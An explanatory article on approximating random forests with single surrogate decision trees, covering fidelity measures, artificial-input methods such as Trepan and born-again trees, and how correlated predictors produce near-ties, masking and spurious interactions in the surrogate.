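# Single-tree surrogates for random forests and the problem of correlated predictors

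## Random forests, single trees and correlated predictors

A random forest is a machine-learning model that predicts by combining the answers of many decision trees, usually several hundred. Leo Breiman gave the method its name and usual form in 2001, and analysts apply it to almost any kind of tabular data, from credit records to medical measurements. A single decision tree is a chart of yes-or-no questions that anyone can follow, but hundreds of trees are too many to follow at once, so researchers have looked for one small tree that can stand in for the whole forest and explain its predictions. Such a tree is called a global surrogate. It is least trustworthy when the model's inputs carry overlapping information, as they usually do in real data.

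### Growing one tree

A decision tree starts with all observations in one group and splits them in two with a question about one predictor, that is, one input variable of the model. For cars, the question might be whether the engine is larger than 230 cubic inches. The tree can then split each half with another question. A group that is not split further is a leaf, and every observation in it receives the same prediction. A regression tree, used when the outcome is a number, predicts the leaf's average, and a classification tree, used when the outcome is a category, predicts the leaf's most common class.

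The standard algorithm, CART (short for classification and regression trees), finds the questions by brute force. At each group, or node, it tries every predictor and every threshold that would divide the observations differently. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the manual page of a widely used Python library, gives the score of a candidate split as

G = (n_L / n) · H(left) + (n_R / n) · H(right)

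where n is the number of observations in the node, n_L and n_R are the numbers that go left and right, and H measures impurity, meaning how mixed the outcomes in a group are. For a numerical outcome H is normally the variance, the average squared distance from the group's mean. For classes a common choice is the Gini impurity, the sum of p(1 − p) over the classes, where p is the share of the group in each class. It is zero when everything in the group belongs to one class. The split with the lowest G wins.

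Six cars are enough to do this by hand. They come from a set of 32 that the magazine *Motor Trend* described in 1974, according to R Documentation's *mtcars*. *Making a Correlation Matrix*, a tutorial for the programming language R, prints their figures. The outcome is fuel economy, and the two predictors are engine size (displacement) and weight.

| Car | Miles per gallon | Displacement (cubic inches) | Weight (1,000 lb) |
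|---|---|---|---|
| Datsun 710 | 22.8 | 108 | 2.320 |
| Volvo 142E | 21.4 | 121 | 2.780 |
| Mazda RX4 | 21.0 | 160 | 2.620 |
| Mazda RX4 Wag | 21.0 | 160 | 2.875 |
| Ferrari Dino | 19.7 | 145 | 2.770 |
| Maserati Bora | 15.0 | 301 | 3.570 |

The six cars average 20.15 miles per gallon, with a variance of 6.13. There are four possible cuts on displacement, because the two Mazdas share a value, and five on weight. The cut between 121 and 145 cubic inches puts the Datsun and the Volvo on one side (variance 0.49) and the other four cars on the other (variance 6.09), so G is 4.22, a small improvement on 6.13. The cut between 160 and 301 isolates the Maserati. A single car has zero variance and the remaining five have a variance of 0.99, so G drops to 0.82. No other cut on displacement gives a G close to that.

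A cut on weight does exactly as well. The Maserati is also the heaviest car, so a cut at about 3,220 pounds produces the same two groups and the same 0.82. The tie recurs one level down, where the best cut among the other five cars separates the Datsun, which has both the smallest engine and the lowest weight. A program has to break such ties by an arbitrary rule, such as column order or a random number. The two predictors would not tie if the outcome were the number of cylinders (four in the Datsun and the Volvo, eight in the Maserati, six in the rest). A cut on displacement at 133 cubic inches would then reduce the Gini impurity from 0.61 to 0.25, while the best cut on weight would reduce it only to 0.40.

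CART repeats the search inside each new group until the group is pure or too small to divide, or until the tree reaches a preset depth. The search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best split at each step without checking whether a worse one would lead to a better tree later. Programs use greedy search because finding the best possible tree is computationally intractable in general. According to the scikit-learn documentation, the resulting trees are unstable, since a small change in the data can produce a completely different tree.

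### From one tree to a forest

*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) uses the instability by growing each tree on a bootstrap sample, which is drawn with replacement and has the same size as the original sample. Some observations therefore appear several times, and about a third do not appear at all. With the six cars, a bootstrap sample has a (5/6)⁶, or 33%, chance of containing no Maserati, and a tree grown on such a sample cannot begin with the split above.

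Random forests also add randomness within each tree by drawing a few predictors at random at every split and considering only those. The number drawn is called mtry, after a setting in R, and common defaults are the square root of the total number of predictors or a third of the total. If displacement and weight were the only predictors and mtry were one, roughly half the trees would split first on displacement and the other half on weight. When mtry equals the total number of predictors, the method reduces to an older one called bagging. Breiman's algorithm grows each tree to full size, without pruning. The forest's prediction for a new observation is the average of the trees' predictions or, for classification, the class with the most votes.

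In Breiman's tests the forest had a lower error than its individual trees on all 19 datasets. On a set of spoken vowels the average tree misclassified 30.4% of cases and the forest 3.4%; on breast cancer data the figures were 6.3% and 2.9%. The gaps are large, though they somewhat overstate the forest's advantage, because the individual trees were randomised and unpruned. A tree grown carefully on all the data might have done better.

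The usual explanation is statistical. Liu and Mazumder (2024), in *Randomization Can Reduce Both Bias and Variance*, restate the textbook formula. If each of B trees has variance σ² (here, how much its prediction would change from one training set to another) and any two trees have correlation γ, their average has variance

γσ² + ((1 − γ) / B) σ²

As trees are added, the second term shrinks toward zero but the first stays the same. With 500 trees, averaging removes about 40% of the variance when γ = 0.6 and about 70% when γ = 0.3. Drawing predictors at random lowers γ, which is the correlation between trees, not between predictors. It also usually makes each tree worse, because the tree may not be able to use the best predictor, so Breiman experimented with mtry to find a balance. On a sonar dataset with 60 predictors, he found that single trees stopped improving once mtry passed about four,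 while the correlation between them kept rising.

Restricting each split to a random subset of predictors can do more than reduce variance. Liu and Mazumder simulated an outcome that depended smoothly on one predictor and, within a narrow band of values, on a second. Greedy trees that could use any predictor kept splitting on the first and missed the band. Random subsets forced some splits onto the second, and the forest's test error was 37% lower than that of bagging.

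Combining many different trees makes a random forest accurate but also hard to interpret. Breiman called a forest "impenetrable as far as simple interpretations of its mechanism go". In one of his simulations, with ten classes and 1,000 weak predictors, the individual trees were wrong 60% of the time and the forest 2.8%, so a single tree can predict very differently from its forest. The trees can also be large. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve ways of making a forest readable, one of which is to take its most typical tree. In a simulation with only two predictors, that tree had 330 splits, and a forest of 500 such trees would have 165,000.

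### What a surrogate has to match

Mairhöfer and colleagues define a surrogate model as an interpretable prediction model that approximates a complex one. A global surrogate approximates the complex model over a whole dataset, while a local one does so only near a single observation. A global surrogate tree therefore drastically compresses a random forest into one decision tree. In the experiments in *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation* (2026), surrogates generally matched the forest better as they grew from one tree to several.

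"Match" can mean several things, and much confusion about surrogates comes from conflating them. Prediction fidelity is how closely the surrogate's predictions agree with the forest's. Mairhöfer and colleagues measured it by the typical gap between the two sets of numbers, or by the share of cases in which the two assign different classes. Structural similarity is how closely the variables that the surrogate splits on agree with those that the forest splits on. Accuracy is how closely the surrogate's predictions agree with the true outcomes rather than with the forest. Even an accurate tree may not have found the predictors that drive the outcome, because a predictor with no effect of its own can forecast well if it is correlated with one that has an effect.

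Prediction fidelity and structural similarity can disagree. In one simulation, only eight of 100 predictors influenced the outcome. The forest's most typical tree matched the forest's use of predictors more closely than any other method did, but it had the lowest prediction fidelity, and its 671 splits included all 92 irrelevant predictors. In a simulation where the outcome depended on an interaction between two predictors, a rule-based method called RuleFit reproduced the forest's predictions best but had low structural similarity. Anyone who took its rules as a description of how the forest made its predictions would have been misled, and the high fidelity score would have encouraged the mistake.

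A surrogate can look identical to an ordinary decision tree, but the simplest kind learns from the forest's predictions instead of the true outcomes. The analyst replaces the outcome column with the forest's output and runs the same algorithm. The resulting tree therefore describes the forest, and a faithful surrogate will repeat the forest's errors. Mairhöfer and colleagues grew both kinds of tree with the same settings. In one test, on recognising digits from a faulty seven-segment display with 17 irrelevant predictors added, the ordinary tree agreed with the forest's predictions better than the surrogate did. This can happen because the forest learned from the same outcomes as the ordinary tree, so a good fidelity score does not show by itself that a tree has captured anything specific to the forest.

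### Correlation and association

Two predictors are correlated when they tend to rise and fall together, or when one tends to fall as the other rises. The usual measure, Pearson's coefficient, is their covariance (the average product of their deviations from their means) divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no linear relation. Engine size and car weight are correlated because heavy cars need big engines, which add weight. *Correlogram in R*, from Stats and R, calculates their correlation as 0.89 across 32 cars from *Motor Trend*, and a Carnegie Mellon University chart gives 0.93 for Auto MPG, a dataset of 398 car models.

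Association is a broader notion than correlation. Two predictors are associated whenever knowing one helps to guess the other, whatever the shape of the relation. A house's electricity use may be high on both freezing and very hot days, so that its correlation with temperature is near zero although temperature largely determines it. The broader notion is also needed for categories. Auto MPG records where a car was made as 1, 2 or 3, and since the order of those codes means nothing, a correlation between the code and the car's weight means very little, even if the regions did build cars of different sizes. Aria, Gnasso and colleagues (2024) used Auto MPG in *Extending Explainable Ensemble Trees (E2Tree) to regression contexts* to illustrate a surrogate tree that they claim accounts for associations between predictors.

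Correlation among predictors need not make a forest less accurate. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *When do Random Forests work?*, simulated data with a fixed amount of noise and found that stronger correlation could lower the error of both forests and bagging, and that forests tended to do better than bagging in that setting. The random draw of predictors made no difference only when the predictors were perfectly correlated, because every draw then offers the same information. Correlation does make a forest harder to interpret, since, as Breiman noted, a forest splits about equally often on each of two identical predictors.

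A single tree uses only one predictor at each split, so if engine size and weight would divide the cars in the same way, the tree shows just one of them there. Someone who treats that tree as a summary of the forest will credit the whole effect to the predictor shown, even if it was chosen because it fit only slightly better or came first in the column order.

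## Fitting one tree to the forest's predictions

The simplest and most common surrogate is a decision tree grown on the forest's predictions. Researchers call this approach model distillation, model extraction or oracle coaching, where the "oracle" is the complex model whose predictions are the training labels. The method uses only the forest's predictions, not the splits inside its trees, so it works just as well for neural networks, and the first well-known version was built for them.

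### The procedure

1. Train the forest as usual and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. Choose a set of inputs, that is, rows of predictor values. The forest's own training rows are the simplest choice.
3. Run the forest on every row and record its predictions.
4. Grow one tree on those rows, with the recorded predictions as the outcome, and stop it while it is still small enough to read.
5. Run the forest and the tree on rows that neither has met in training, and measure how closely their predictions agree.

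In step 4, CART searches for splits as before, except that the impurity H now measures how mixed the forest's predictions are. The analyst limits the tree's size by capping its depth or number of leaves, or by setting a minimum leaf size. Mairhöfer and colleagues required every leaf to hold at least 10% of the training rows, which allows at most ten leaves.

For a numerical outcome the usual score in step 5 is R², which Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, use as their measure of fidelity:

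R² = 1 − Σ(fᵢ − tᵢ)² / Σ(fᵢ − f̄)²

Here fᵢ is the forest's prediction for row i, tᵢ is the tree's, and f̄ is the average of the forest's predictions. A score of 1 means the tree matches the forest's prediction on every row, and 0 means it does no better than predicting f̄ for every row. The formula does not use the true outcomes.

For classes, the simplest score is the share of rows to which both models assign the same class. That share can be high even for a useless tree. If a forest labels 88% of patients as low risk, a tree with no splits that labels everyone low risk agrees with it 88% of the time. The F1 score avoids this problem by measuring agreement only on the class of interest, here high risk. It combines the share of the tree's high-risk labels that match the forest's with the share of the forest's high-risk labels that the tree reproduces, so the tree without splits scores zero.

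Readers of the finished tree tend to assume that the predictors near the top matter most to the forest. Hall (2018) explains in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* that predictors that appear high and often count as important, and that predictors directly above or below one another may interact. In his test on simulated data with four relevant and eight irrelevant predictors, the surrogate tree placed the four relevant ones prominently. He also warns that few theoretical guarantees link such a tree to the model it approximates, so the analyst should always report an error measure with the tree.

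### High fidelity with low accuracy

A small example with invented numbers shows how much fidelity and accuracy can differ. Suppose an analyst runs a trained forest on six cars that were not in its training data. The single weight cut that best fits the forest's predictions falls between 2,700 and 3,200 pounds, so the surrogate has two leaves, which predict 23 and 16 miles per gallon.

| Car | Weight (1,000 lb) | Forest's prediction | Tree's prediction | True miles per gallon |
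|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 24 | 23 | 28 |
| B | 2.4 | 23 | 23 | 18 |
| C | 2.7 | 22 | 23 | 23 |
| D | 3.2 | 17 | 16 | 21 |
| E | 3.5 | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| F | 3.8 | 15 | 16 | 13 |

The squared gaps between tree and forest add up to 4, and the forest's predictions have a total squared deviation of 77.5 from their average, so fidelity is 1 − 4/77.5, or 0.95. The tree's squared gaps from the true figures add up to 100, and those figures have a total squared deviation of 125.5 from their average, so the tree's R² is only 0.20, compared with 0.38 for the forest. A tree with six leaves could match the forest's predictions exactly, but its R² would then also be 0.38. The two-leaf tree describes the forest well, but the forest is mediocre, so the tree's cut on weight is evidence about the forest's behaviour and only weak evidence about cars.

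Real data produce the same pattern. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, trained a forest on 97 prostate cancer cases. The forest's F1 score against the true classes was 0.749, while their surrogate tree's score against the forest was 0.900. In their main example, a forest that predicted diabetes risk from 384 predictors had an F1 score of 0.24 on test patients. A forest averages over many trees, so its predictions contain less random noise than real outcomes and are easier for a small tree to fit.

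### Choosing the inputs

The forest's training rows are convenient for fitting the surrogate, but each tree in the forest grew on about two-thirds of them, and a fully grown tree nearly reproduces the outcomes in its own sample. The forest's predictions are therefore closer to the recorded outcomes on training rows than on new rows, and a surrogate fitted to the training-row predictions partly relearns the original data. New rows avoid this problem, and they do not need recorded outcomes because the forest supplies the labels. But new rows are often scarce, and each split divides them further, so splits deep in the surrogate rest on very few rows.

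Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996) presents Trepan, an algorithm that approximates a neural network with a decision tree. If fewer than 1,000 training rows reach a node, Trepan generates new rows to reach that number before choosing a split. It draws each predictor's value separately from that predictor's distribution in the training data, subject to the splits higher in the tree, and the network labels the new rows. To decide which node to expand next, Trepan multiplies the share of rows that reach each node by the share of those rows on which the tree disagrees with the network, and picks the node with the highest product. A node that receives 10% of the rows and disagrees with the network on half of them scores 0.05, so Trepan expands it before a node that receives 40% of the rows and disagrees on a tenth, which scores 0.04.

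Craven and Shavlik capped Trepan's trees at 15 splits and compared them with trees grown on the true outcomes by C4.5, a standard algorithm similar to CART. On heart disease data, the networks were right 84.5% of the time, the Trepan trees 81.8% and the C4.5 trees 71.0%. The Trepan trees agreed with the networks on 94.1% of test cases. On a task of finding protein-coding regions in DNA, Trepan used 10 splits on average and C4.5 used 155, yet Trepan was slightly more accurate. The comparison favours Trepan a little, because its splits can combine several conditions ("at least two of these three are true") and are harder to read than single questions.

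Breiman and Nong Shang proposed "born-again trees" in the same year, and bagged trees were among the models they wanted to summarise. *A Comparison of Single Tree Models* (Jiang, 2022) describes how they generated artificial inputs. They picked a real case at random and, half the time, replaced one of its values with the value of the same predictor in another randomly chosen case. Most of each artificial row therefore comes from one real case, whereas Trepan builds the whole row from separate draws. Both methods can produce combinations that never occur, such as a very heavy car with a tiny engine. The next section discusses the damage this does when predictors are correlated.

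For each dataset, Jiang generated ten times as many rows as the original had and labelled them with BART, another method that combines many trees. With depth capped at three, the born-again trees predicted the true outcomes significantly better than CART on all six test datasets, and with caps of four and five, on five of the six. They also had more leaves on most datasets, which accounts for some of the gain. BART was still far more accurate than any single tree, especially on the larger datasets.

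The born-again recipe generates rows for the whole dataset and keeps only those that reach the node being split. Deep in the tree it discards most of them, so getting 100 rows at a node that 1% of rows reach means generating 10,000. Bastani and colleagues instead fitted a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the training data and sampled directly inside each node. They built ten trees with each method for the same diabetes forest and counted how often two trees split on the same variable at the same threshold in the same position. With 2,000 sampled points per split, 52% of the nodes matched under their method and 22% under the born-again recipe. With 20,000 points, the figures were 67% and 25%.

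Even 67% means that a third of the questions changed when nothing about the forest had changed. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, turned this into a statistical test. At each node their method compares the best split with its rivals and estimates the probability that a new batch of artificial rows would put a rival first. It keeps generating rows until the sum of those probabilities is acceptably small. If the current batch has n rows and the comparison with one rival has a p-value of p, the number needed to bring it down to a target α is about

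n′ = n · (z_α / z_p)²

where z_p is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. Going from p = 0.20 to 0.05 takes nearly four times as many rows. The requirement also grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two splits, so a rival that is ten times closer takes a hundred times as many rows. Zhou and colleagues found that near-ties could demand enormous samples, and in practice they stopped at a fixed limit and took whichever split was ahead.

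Zhou and colleagues point out that whether this matters depends on the tree's purpose. If the tree replaces the forest and makes the predictions itself, its splits are the true reason for each prediction, even if chance picked some of them. But a tree meant to explain the forest has to come out the same when someone repeats the procedure. Correlated predictors are the obvious source of near-ties between candidate splits.

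### Reproducing the forest exactly

More rows make the surrogate more stable, but a small tree still only approximates the forest. In principle, a single larger tree can copy the forest exactly. To build it, the analyst attaches a copy of the forest's second tree to each leaf of the first, a copy of the third to each leaf of the result, and so on. Each final leaf corresponds to one combination of the trees' predictions, and the analyst labels it with the majority vote. *On Computing Optimal Tree Ensembles* (Komusiewicz, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) shows that ℓ trees with at most s splits each yield a single tree with at most (s + 1)^ℓ − 1 splits. For ten trees with seven splits each, that limit is about a billion.

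Much of such a tree is usually redundant, but Komusiewicz and colleagues also constructed datasets for which a single tree cannot be small. By their formula, nine trees with seven splits each (63 splits in all) can classify one such dataset perfectly, while a single tree needs at least 58,000 splits to do the same.

Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, wrote an algorithm that finds the smallest exact tree. The forest's thresholds divide the space of possible inputs into boxes, and the forest's vote is constant inside each box. If every box in a region has the same class, the region needs no split. Otherwise the algorithm considers every cut, works out the depth that each side would need, and keeps the cut with the smallest result:

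depth(region) = 1 + min over cuts of max(depth(left), depth(right))

The algorithm stores the answer for each region it solves because the same regions recur many times. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case, and this algorithm's running time grew exponentially with the number of predictors.

Vidal and colleagues tested small forests of ten trees, with at most eight leaves per tree and about 51 leaves per forest. The shallowest single tree that matched the forest on every possible input had 567 leaves on average over six datasets, and 2,279 on breast cancer data. When they minimised the number of leaves instead, the average was 227. Many of these leaves cover inputs unlike any training row, some of which are impossible, such as pregnant men. After they removed every split that had no training rows on one side, 33 leaves remained on average, and mean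 accuracy fell only from 0.804 to 0.803. The pruned tree still agrees with the forest on all the training rows, but not on every possible input.

These figures come from forests that vote on a class. A regression forest averages numbers, so its prediction changes slightly at almost every threshold. Neighbouring boxes therefore seldom share a value, and an exact tree could merge few of them. *PACE* (2026), a paper on shrinking ensembles of trees, accordingly treats exact trees as a different representation of the same model rather than as simplified surrogates, and notes that they may remain large. An analyst who wants a readable tree has to give up some fidelity.

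### Size, linear leaves and significance tests

The price is easy to calculate in one simple case. Suppose the forest's prediction rises in a straight line with one predictor, and that predictor's values are evenly spread. A tree with k equal leaves replaces the line with a staircase, and its fidelity is

R² = 1 − 1/k²

A tree with two leaves reaches a fidelity of 0.75, four leaves give 0.94 and ten give 0.99, so most of the fidelity comes from the first few splits and further gains take many more leaves. If the forest relied equally on ten unrelated predictors, the tree would need many leaves to cover their combinations, and a tree small enough to read would miss most of the forest's behaviour. Zhou and colleagues built a stopping rule that tests whether the forest's predictions within a leaf differ by more than the forest's own sampling error, and found that forests generally contained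 more real structure than a tree of ordinary depth could capture.

A tree with a linear model in each leaf would reproduce the example above without any splits. SLIM (surrogate locally interpretable models) builds such trees. Like CART, it tries every predictor and every cut, but it scores each cut by fitting a linear model to the forest's predictions on each side and adding up the squared errors. The linear models capture steady trends, so the tree splits mainly where a trend changes, for example where weight matters more for one group of cars than for another. The reader has fewer splits to follow and a small equation to read in each leaf.

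Other variants change how the tree chooses its predictor. CART favours predictors with many distinct values, because they offer more cuts to try and so more chances of a good score by luck. Three algorithms avoid this by picking the predictor with a statistical test and only then looking for the cut:

- A conditional inference tree, or CTree, tests whether each predictor is independent of the forest's predictions, or of the errors of a model fitted to them. It splits on the predictor with the smallest p-value and stops when none is significant after a correction for the number of tests.
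- MOB (model-based recursive partitioning) fits a model in the node and tests whether its parameters stay the same across the values of each predictor. It splits on the predictor along which they are least stable.
- GUIDE fits a linear model and checks whether its errors tend to be positive for some values of a predictor and negative for others. It also tests pairs of predictors for interactions.

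CTree and MOB can have either a constant or a linear model in each leaf. Mairhöfer and colleagues used constants for both, and Herbinger and colleagues used linear models for all four methods, so the "MOB" results in the two studies come from rather different trees.

### Comparing the four variants

Herbinger and colleagues tested SLIM, GUIDE, MOB and CTree as surrogates in three simulations, each with 1,000 training rows, 500 test rows and 100 repetitions. They used the surrogates to explain a correctly specified regression model and XGBoost, which builds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it, but did not test them on a random forest. They measured fidelity by test R², readability by the number of leaves, and stability by the Rand index.

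The Rand index measures how similarly two trees group the same rows. It is the share of all pairs of rows that both trees put together or both keep apart. If one tree divides six cars into ABC and DEF and another into AB and CDEF, they agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, and the index is 0.67. Herbinger and colleagues calculated it only between trees with the same number of leaves, because the number of leaves affects the score.

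In the first simulation, the effect of one predictor changed smoothly with the value of another. A tree needs many splits to approximate a smooth change. The results for SLIM as a surrogate for XGBoost show how much each extra leaf improved the fit. The first column is the smallest relative improvement in fit that SLIM required to make another split.

| Required improvement | Average number of leaves | Range over 100 runs | Test R² |
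|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.3 | 2–6 | 0.963 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2–14 | 0.981 |
| 5% | 14.3 | 8–17 | 0.991 |

Using six times as many leaves raised R² by less than 0.03. With the same 10% setting, one run could produce two leaves and another fourteen, so the model's apparent complexity depended heavily on the sample. MOB and CTree reached about the same fidelity with 11 to 14 leaves on average, and their trees varied less in size.

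In the second simulation, the slope of one predictor differed between sharp subgroups defined by two others. SLIM and GUIDE split on those two and, at the 5% setting, always ended with four leaves. MOB and CTree mostly split on the predictor whose slope changed, needed many more leaves, and had lower fidelity. In the third simulation, which mixed smooth changes with subgroups, SLIM and GUIDE had a slightly better balance of fidelity and size, while MOB and CTree gave more stable groupings. Herbinger and colleagues recommend SLIM or GUIDE for finding subgroups and MOB or CTree for smooth interactions, and suggest that a tree may be the wrong kind of surrogate where smooth interactions dominate.

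Those recommendations do not cover correlated predictors, because all three simulations drew the predictors independently. There is little reason to expect the significance tests to help. They remove the advantage of predictors with many distinct values, but if engine size and weight carry nearly the same information, both will have tiny p-values, and the tree will split on whichever happens to have the smaller one.

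The Rand index would not reveal the problem either. Herbinger and colleagues assume that two trees that group the rows identically also have the same interpretation, which is reasonable when the predictors are independent. But among the six *Motor Trend* cars, cuts on weight and on displacement both isolate the Maserati. Two surrogates that differed only in that choice would have a Rand index of 1, although one would attribute the Maserati's poor fuel economy to its weight and the other to its engine.

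## How correlated predictors mislead a surrogate tree

Among the six *Motor Trend* cars, a cut on weight and a cut on displacement tied exactly. Exact ties are rare in larger datasets, but near-ties are common when two predictors are strongly correlated. A surrogate may then split on a predictor that has no effect of its own, omit one that the forest uses, or suggest an interaction that does not exist. Its fidelity score can stay high in all these cases.

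### Near-ties

A simple case shows how close the competition is. The derivation is an original calculation that uses only standard facts about the normal distribution. Suppose that

Y = βX₁ + noise

and that a second predictor, X₂, has no effect of its own but has correlation ρ with X₁. Both predictors follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

CART looks for the split that reduces the variance of Y the most. When a split divides the observations into equal halves, the reduction is the squared distance between either half's average and the overall average, which is 0 here. The best cut on a normal predictor is at zero. Observations with X₁ above zero have an average X₁ of √(2/π), or about 0.80, so their average Y is β√(2/π). The reduction in variance is therefore

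gain(X₁) = 2β²/π

Now take the cut on X₂. Observations with X₂ above zero have an average X₂ of √(2/π), but their average X₁ is only ρ times that, because the expected value of X₁ for a given X₂ is ρX₂. Their average Y is βρ√(2/π), which gives

gain(X₂) = 2β²ρ²/π

The irrelevant predictor's gain is ρ² times that of the predictor that drives the outcome, or 81% at ρ = 0.9. It would be 86% at ρ = 0.93, the correlation between engine size and weight in Auto MPG. The constant 2/π also appears in *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), which proves that the best single cut on a normal variable captures that fraction of its variance, about 64%.

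X₁ would always beat X₂ in an infinite sample, but chance can reverse the order in a finite one because the two cuts differ on few observations. At ρ = 0.9, cuts at zero send 86% of observations to the same side, so only the other 14% affect which cut fits better. If β is 1 and the noise has variance 1, a normal approximation gives X₂ about a 16% chance of beating X₁ in a sample of 100, and less than a 0.1% chance in a sample of 1,000. But a node three levels down in a tree grown on 1,000 observations holds only about 125 of them, so X₂ is more likely to beat X₁ in the lower splits.

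### Learning from the forest narrows the gap

A surrogate learns from the forest's predictions instead of Y, and a forest usually makes some use of both predictors. Suppose that β is 1 and that the forest has learned the function 0.7X₁ + 0.3X₂. Among observations with X₁ above zero, the forest's average prediction is (0.7 + 0.3ρ)√(2/π). Among those with X₂ above zero, it is (0.7ρ + 0.3)√(2/π). The ratio of the gains is therefore

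gain(X₂) / gain(X₁) = ((0.7ρ + 0.3) / (0.7 + 0.3ρ))²

At ρ = 0.9, the ratio is (0.93/0.97)², or about 92%, compared with 81% for a tree fitted to the true outcomes. If the forest weighted the two predictors equally, the ratio would be 100% and the surrogate would be equally likely to choose either one.

A narrower gap does not necessarily make the choice between X₁ and X₂ less repeatable, because the forest's predictions contain less noise than the outcomes. In the same approximation, a surrogate fitted to 100 rows of this forest's predictions splits on X₂ about 2.5% of the time, compared with 16% for a tree fitted to noisy outcomes. With more rows, it would almost always choose X₁.

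This stability holds only for one particular forest. If another training sample or random seed produces a forest that favours X₂, the surrogate will split on X₂, and extra rows will only make it do so more consistently. Forests can do this. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) reviews experiments in which, at correlations close to 1, a predictor that was merely correlated with the most predictive one could receive the highest importance score.

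Near-ties can also be hard to settle when the forest stays the same. Zhou and colleagues trained one forest on simulated data with five independent predictors and fitted 100 surrogate trees to it, drawing new artificial rows for each tree. The trees agreed with the forest on 95% of cases on average. Their structures varied when the limit was 10,000 or 100,000 rows per split, and all 100 trees had the same structure only when the limit was a million.

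Zhou and colleagues built surrogate trees for a forest trained on 836 patients' answers to an 88-question depression questionnaire. Even with up to 500,000 artificial rows per split, 14 of 100 repetitions produced a tree other than the most common one. They suggest that the many available questions and cut-offs made the best splits hard to tell apart. Questions about the symptoms of one illness probably overlap a good deal, although Zhou and colleagues did not measure how much. They also did not test whether a forest trained on a new sample of patients would lead to a different tree.

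### One predictor hides another

A forest uses X₂ because each split considers only a random subset of the predictors. With ten predictors and an mtry of three, X₁ is available at 30% of splits. X₂ is available without X₁ at another 23%, where it can replace X₁ with a modest loss in split quality. If the other eight predictors carry no information, about 44% of the first splits on either X₁ or X₂ will use X₂, even though it has no effect on the outcome.

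Unlike the forest, a surrogate tree normally compares all ten predictors at every split, so it can choose X₁ every time because of a small but consistent advantage. The forest divides its splits between the two predictors, while the tree concentrates on one. Statisticians call it masking when a predictor such as X₂ never appears in the tree despite being a close second at several splits.

In the example above, the forest's predictions depend on X₂, but someone reading the tree would naturally conclude that they do not. Raising X₂ by one unit while holding X₁ fixed changes the forest's prediction, 0.7X₁ + 0.3X₂, by 0.3, whereas a tree that splits only on X₁ predicts no change. Such a tree could still reach an R² of 0.98 with enough leaves, because at ρ = 0.9 the part of X₂ that X₁ does not predict accounts for only about 2% of the variance in the forest's predictions.

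Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, report a clear example. They generated datasets of 1,000 observations in which X₁ alone determined the class, trained a single tree and a forest on each, and limited all trees to a depth of two. They then calculated each predictor's share of the total importance. In the datasets without label noise, the results were:

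| Correlation between X₁ and X₂ | Single tree: X₁ / X₂ | Forest: X₁ / X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.84 / 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.83 / 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.61 / 0.39 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.49 / 0.51 |

The forest gave X₂ some importance even when the predictors were uncorrelated, because it sometimes had no better predictor to split on, but X₂'s share more than doubled at a correlation of 0.9. Ayad and colleagues fitted the single tree to the true classes, so it was not a surrogate. However, both models had an accuracy of 1.00 in all four rows, so the forest's predicted classes were practically the same as the true ones, and a surrogate fitted to them would have been much the same tree.

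That tree matches the data, where only X₁ matters, but misrepresents the forest, where X₂ accounts for well over a third of the total importance. An analyst who wants to know what drives the outcome might prefer the tree, but one concerned with what will happen if X₂ is recorded badly next year needs to know that the forest uses it.

In real data, it is often unclear which of several correlated predictors is relevant, or whether any single one is. Renard, Woloszko and colleagues (2019) point out in *Concept Tree* that a surrogate may arbitrarily pick one variable from a group that carries similar information, such as several measures of unemployment, and so give a false sense of simplicity. They propose a tree that makes each split within such a group.

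### False interactions

Two predictors interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Hall's advice, which matches common practice, is to treat predictors that appear directly above and below each other in a surrogate tree as possibly interacting. Correlated predictors can produce this pattern even when the forest contains no interaction.

Suppose the forest's prediction is the average of X₁ and X₂, with ρ = 0.9 as before. A change in X₁ then has the same effect whatever the value of X₂. The best first cuts on the two predictors reduce the variance equally, so suppose the tree splits on X₁ at zero. In the half where X₁ is positive, the best further cut on X₁ is at 0.98 and reduces the variance by 0.222, while the best cut on X₂ is at 0.95 and reduces it by 0.223. The cut on X₂ is slightly better because the tree has already used some of the information in X₁ but none of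 what X₂ adds to it. In the other half, by symmetry, the tree splits on X₂ at −0.95.

The finished tree splits on whether X₁ is positive, then on X₂, at 0.95 if X₁ is positive and at −0.95 if it is negative. The tree is approximating a plain average with four flat steps, and it alternates between the predictors because each adds a little information to the other. A reader could wrongly conclude from these splits that the relevant threshold for X₂ depends on X₁.

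Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, describe the general problem. If the true relationship is a curve in one variable, a model can reproduce it with that variable alone or with a combination of variables highly correlated with it. The two are hard to tell apart from the data, so even a very accurate model may contain substantial interactions that are absent from the true relationship.

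When a tree chooses a split, Friedman and Popescu's remedy multiplies a predictor's score by a factor κ, larger than 1, if the tree has already split on that predictor higher up the same path. In the example above, a κ of 1.01 would be enough to make the tree split on X₁ again. They recommend the largest value that does not reduce predictive performance, so that the model can still include real interactions. They designed the method for ensembles, where X₂ can still appear in other trees. In a single surrogate tree, the same rule removes the false interaction by leaving X₂ out altogether.

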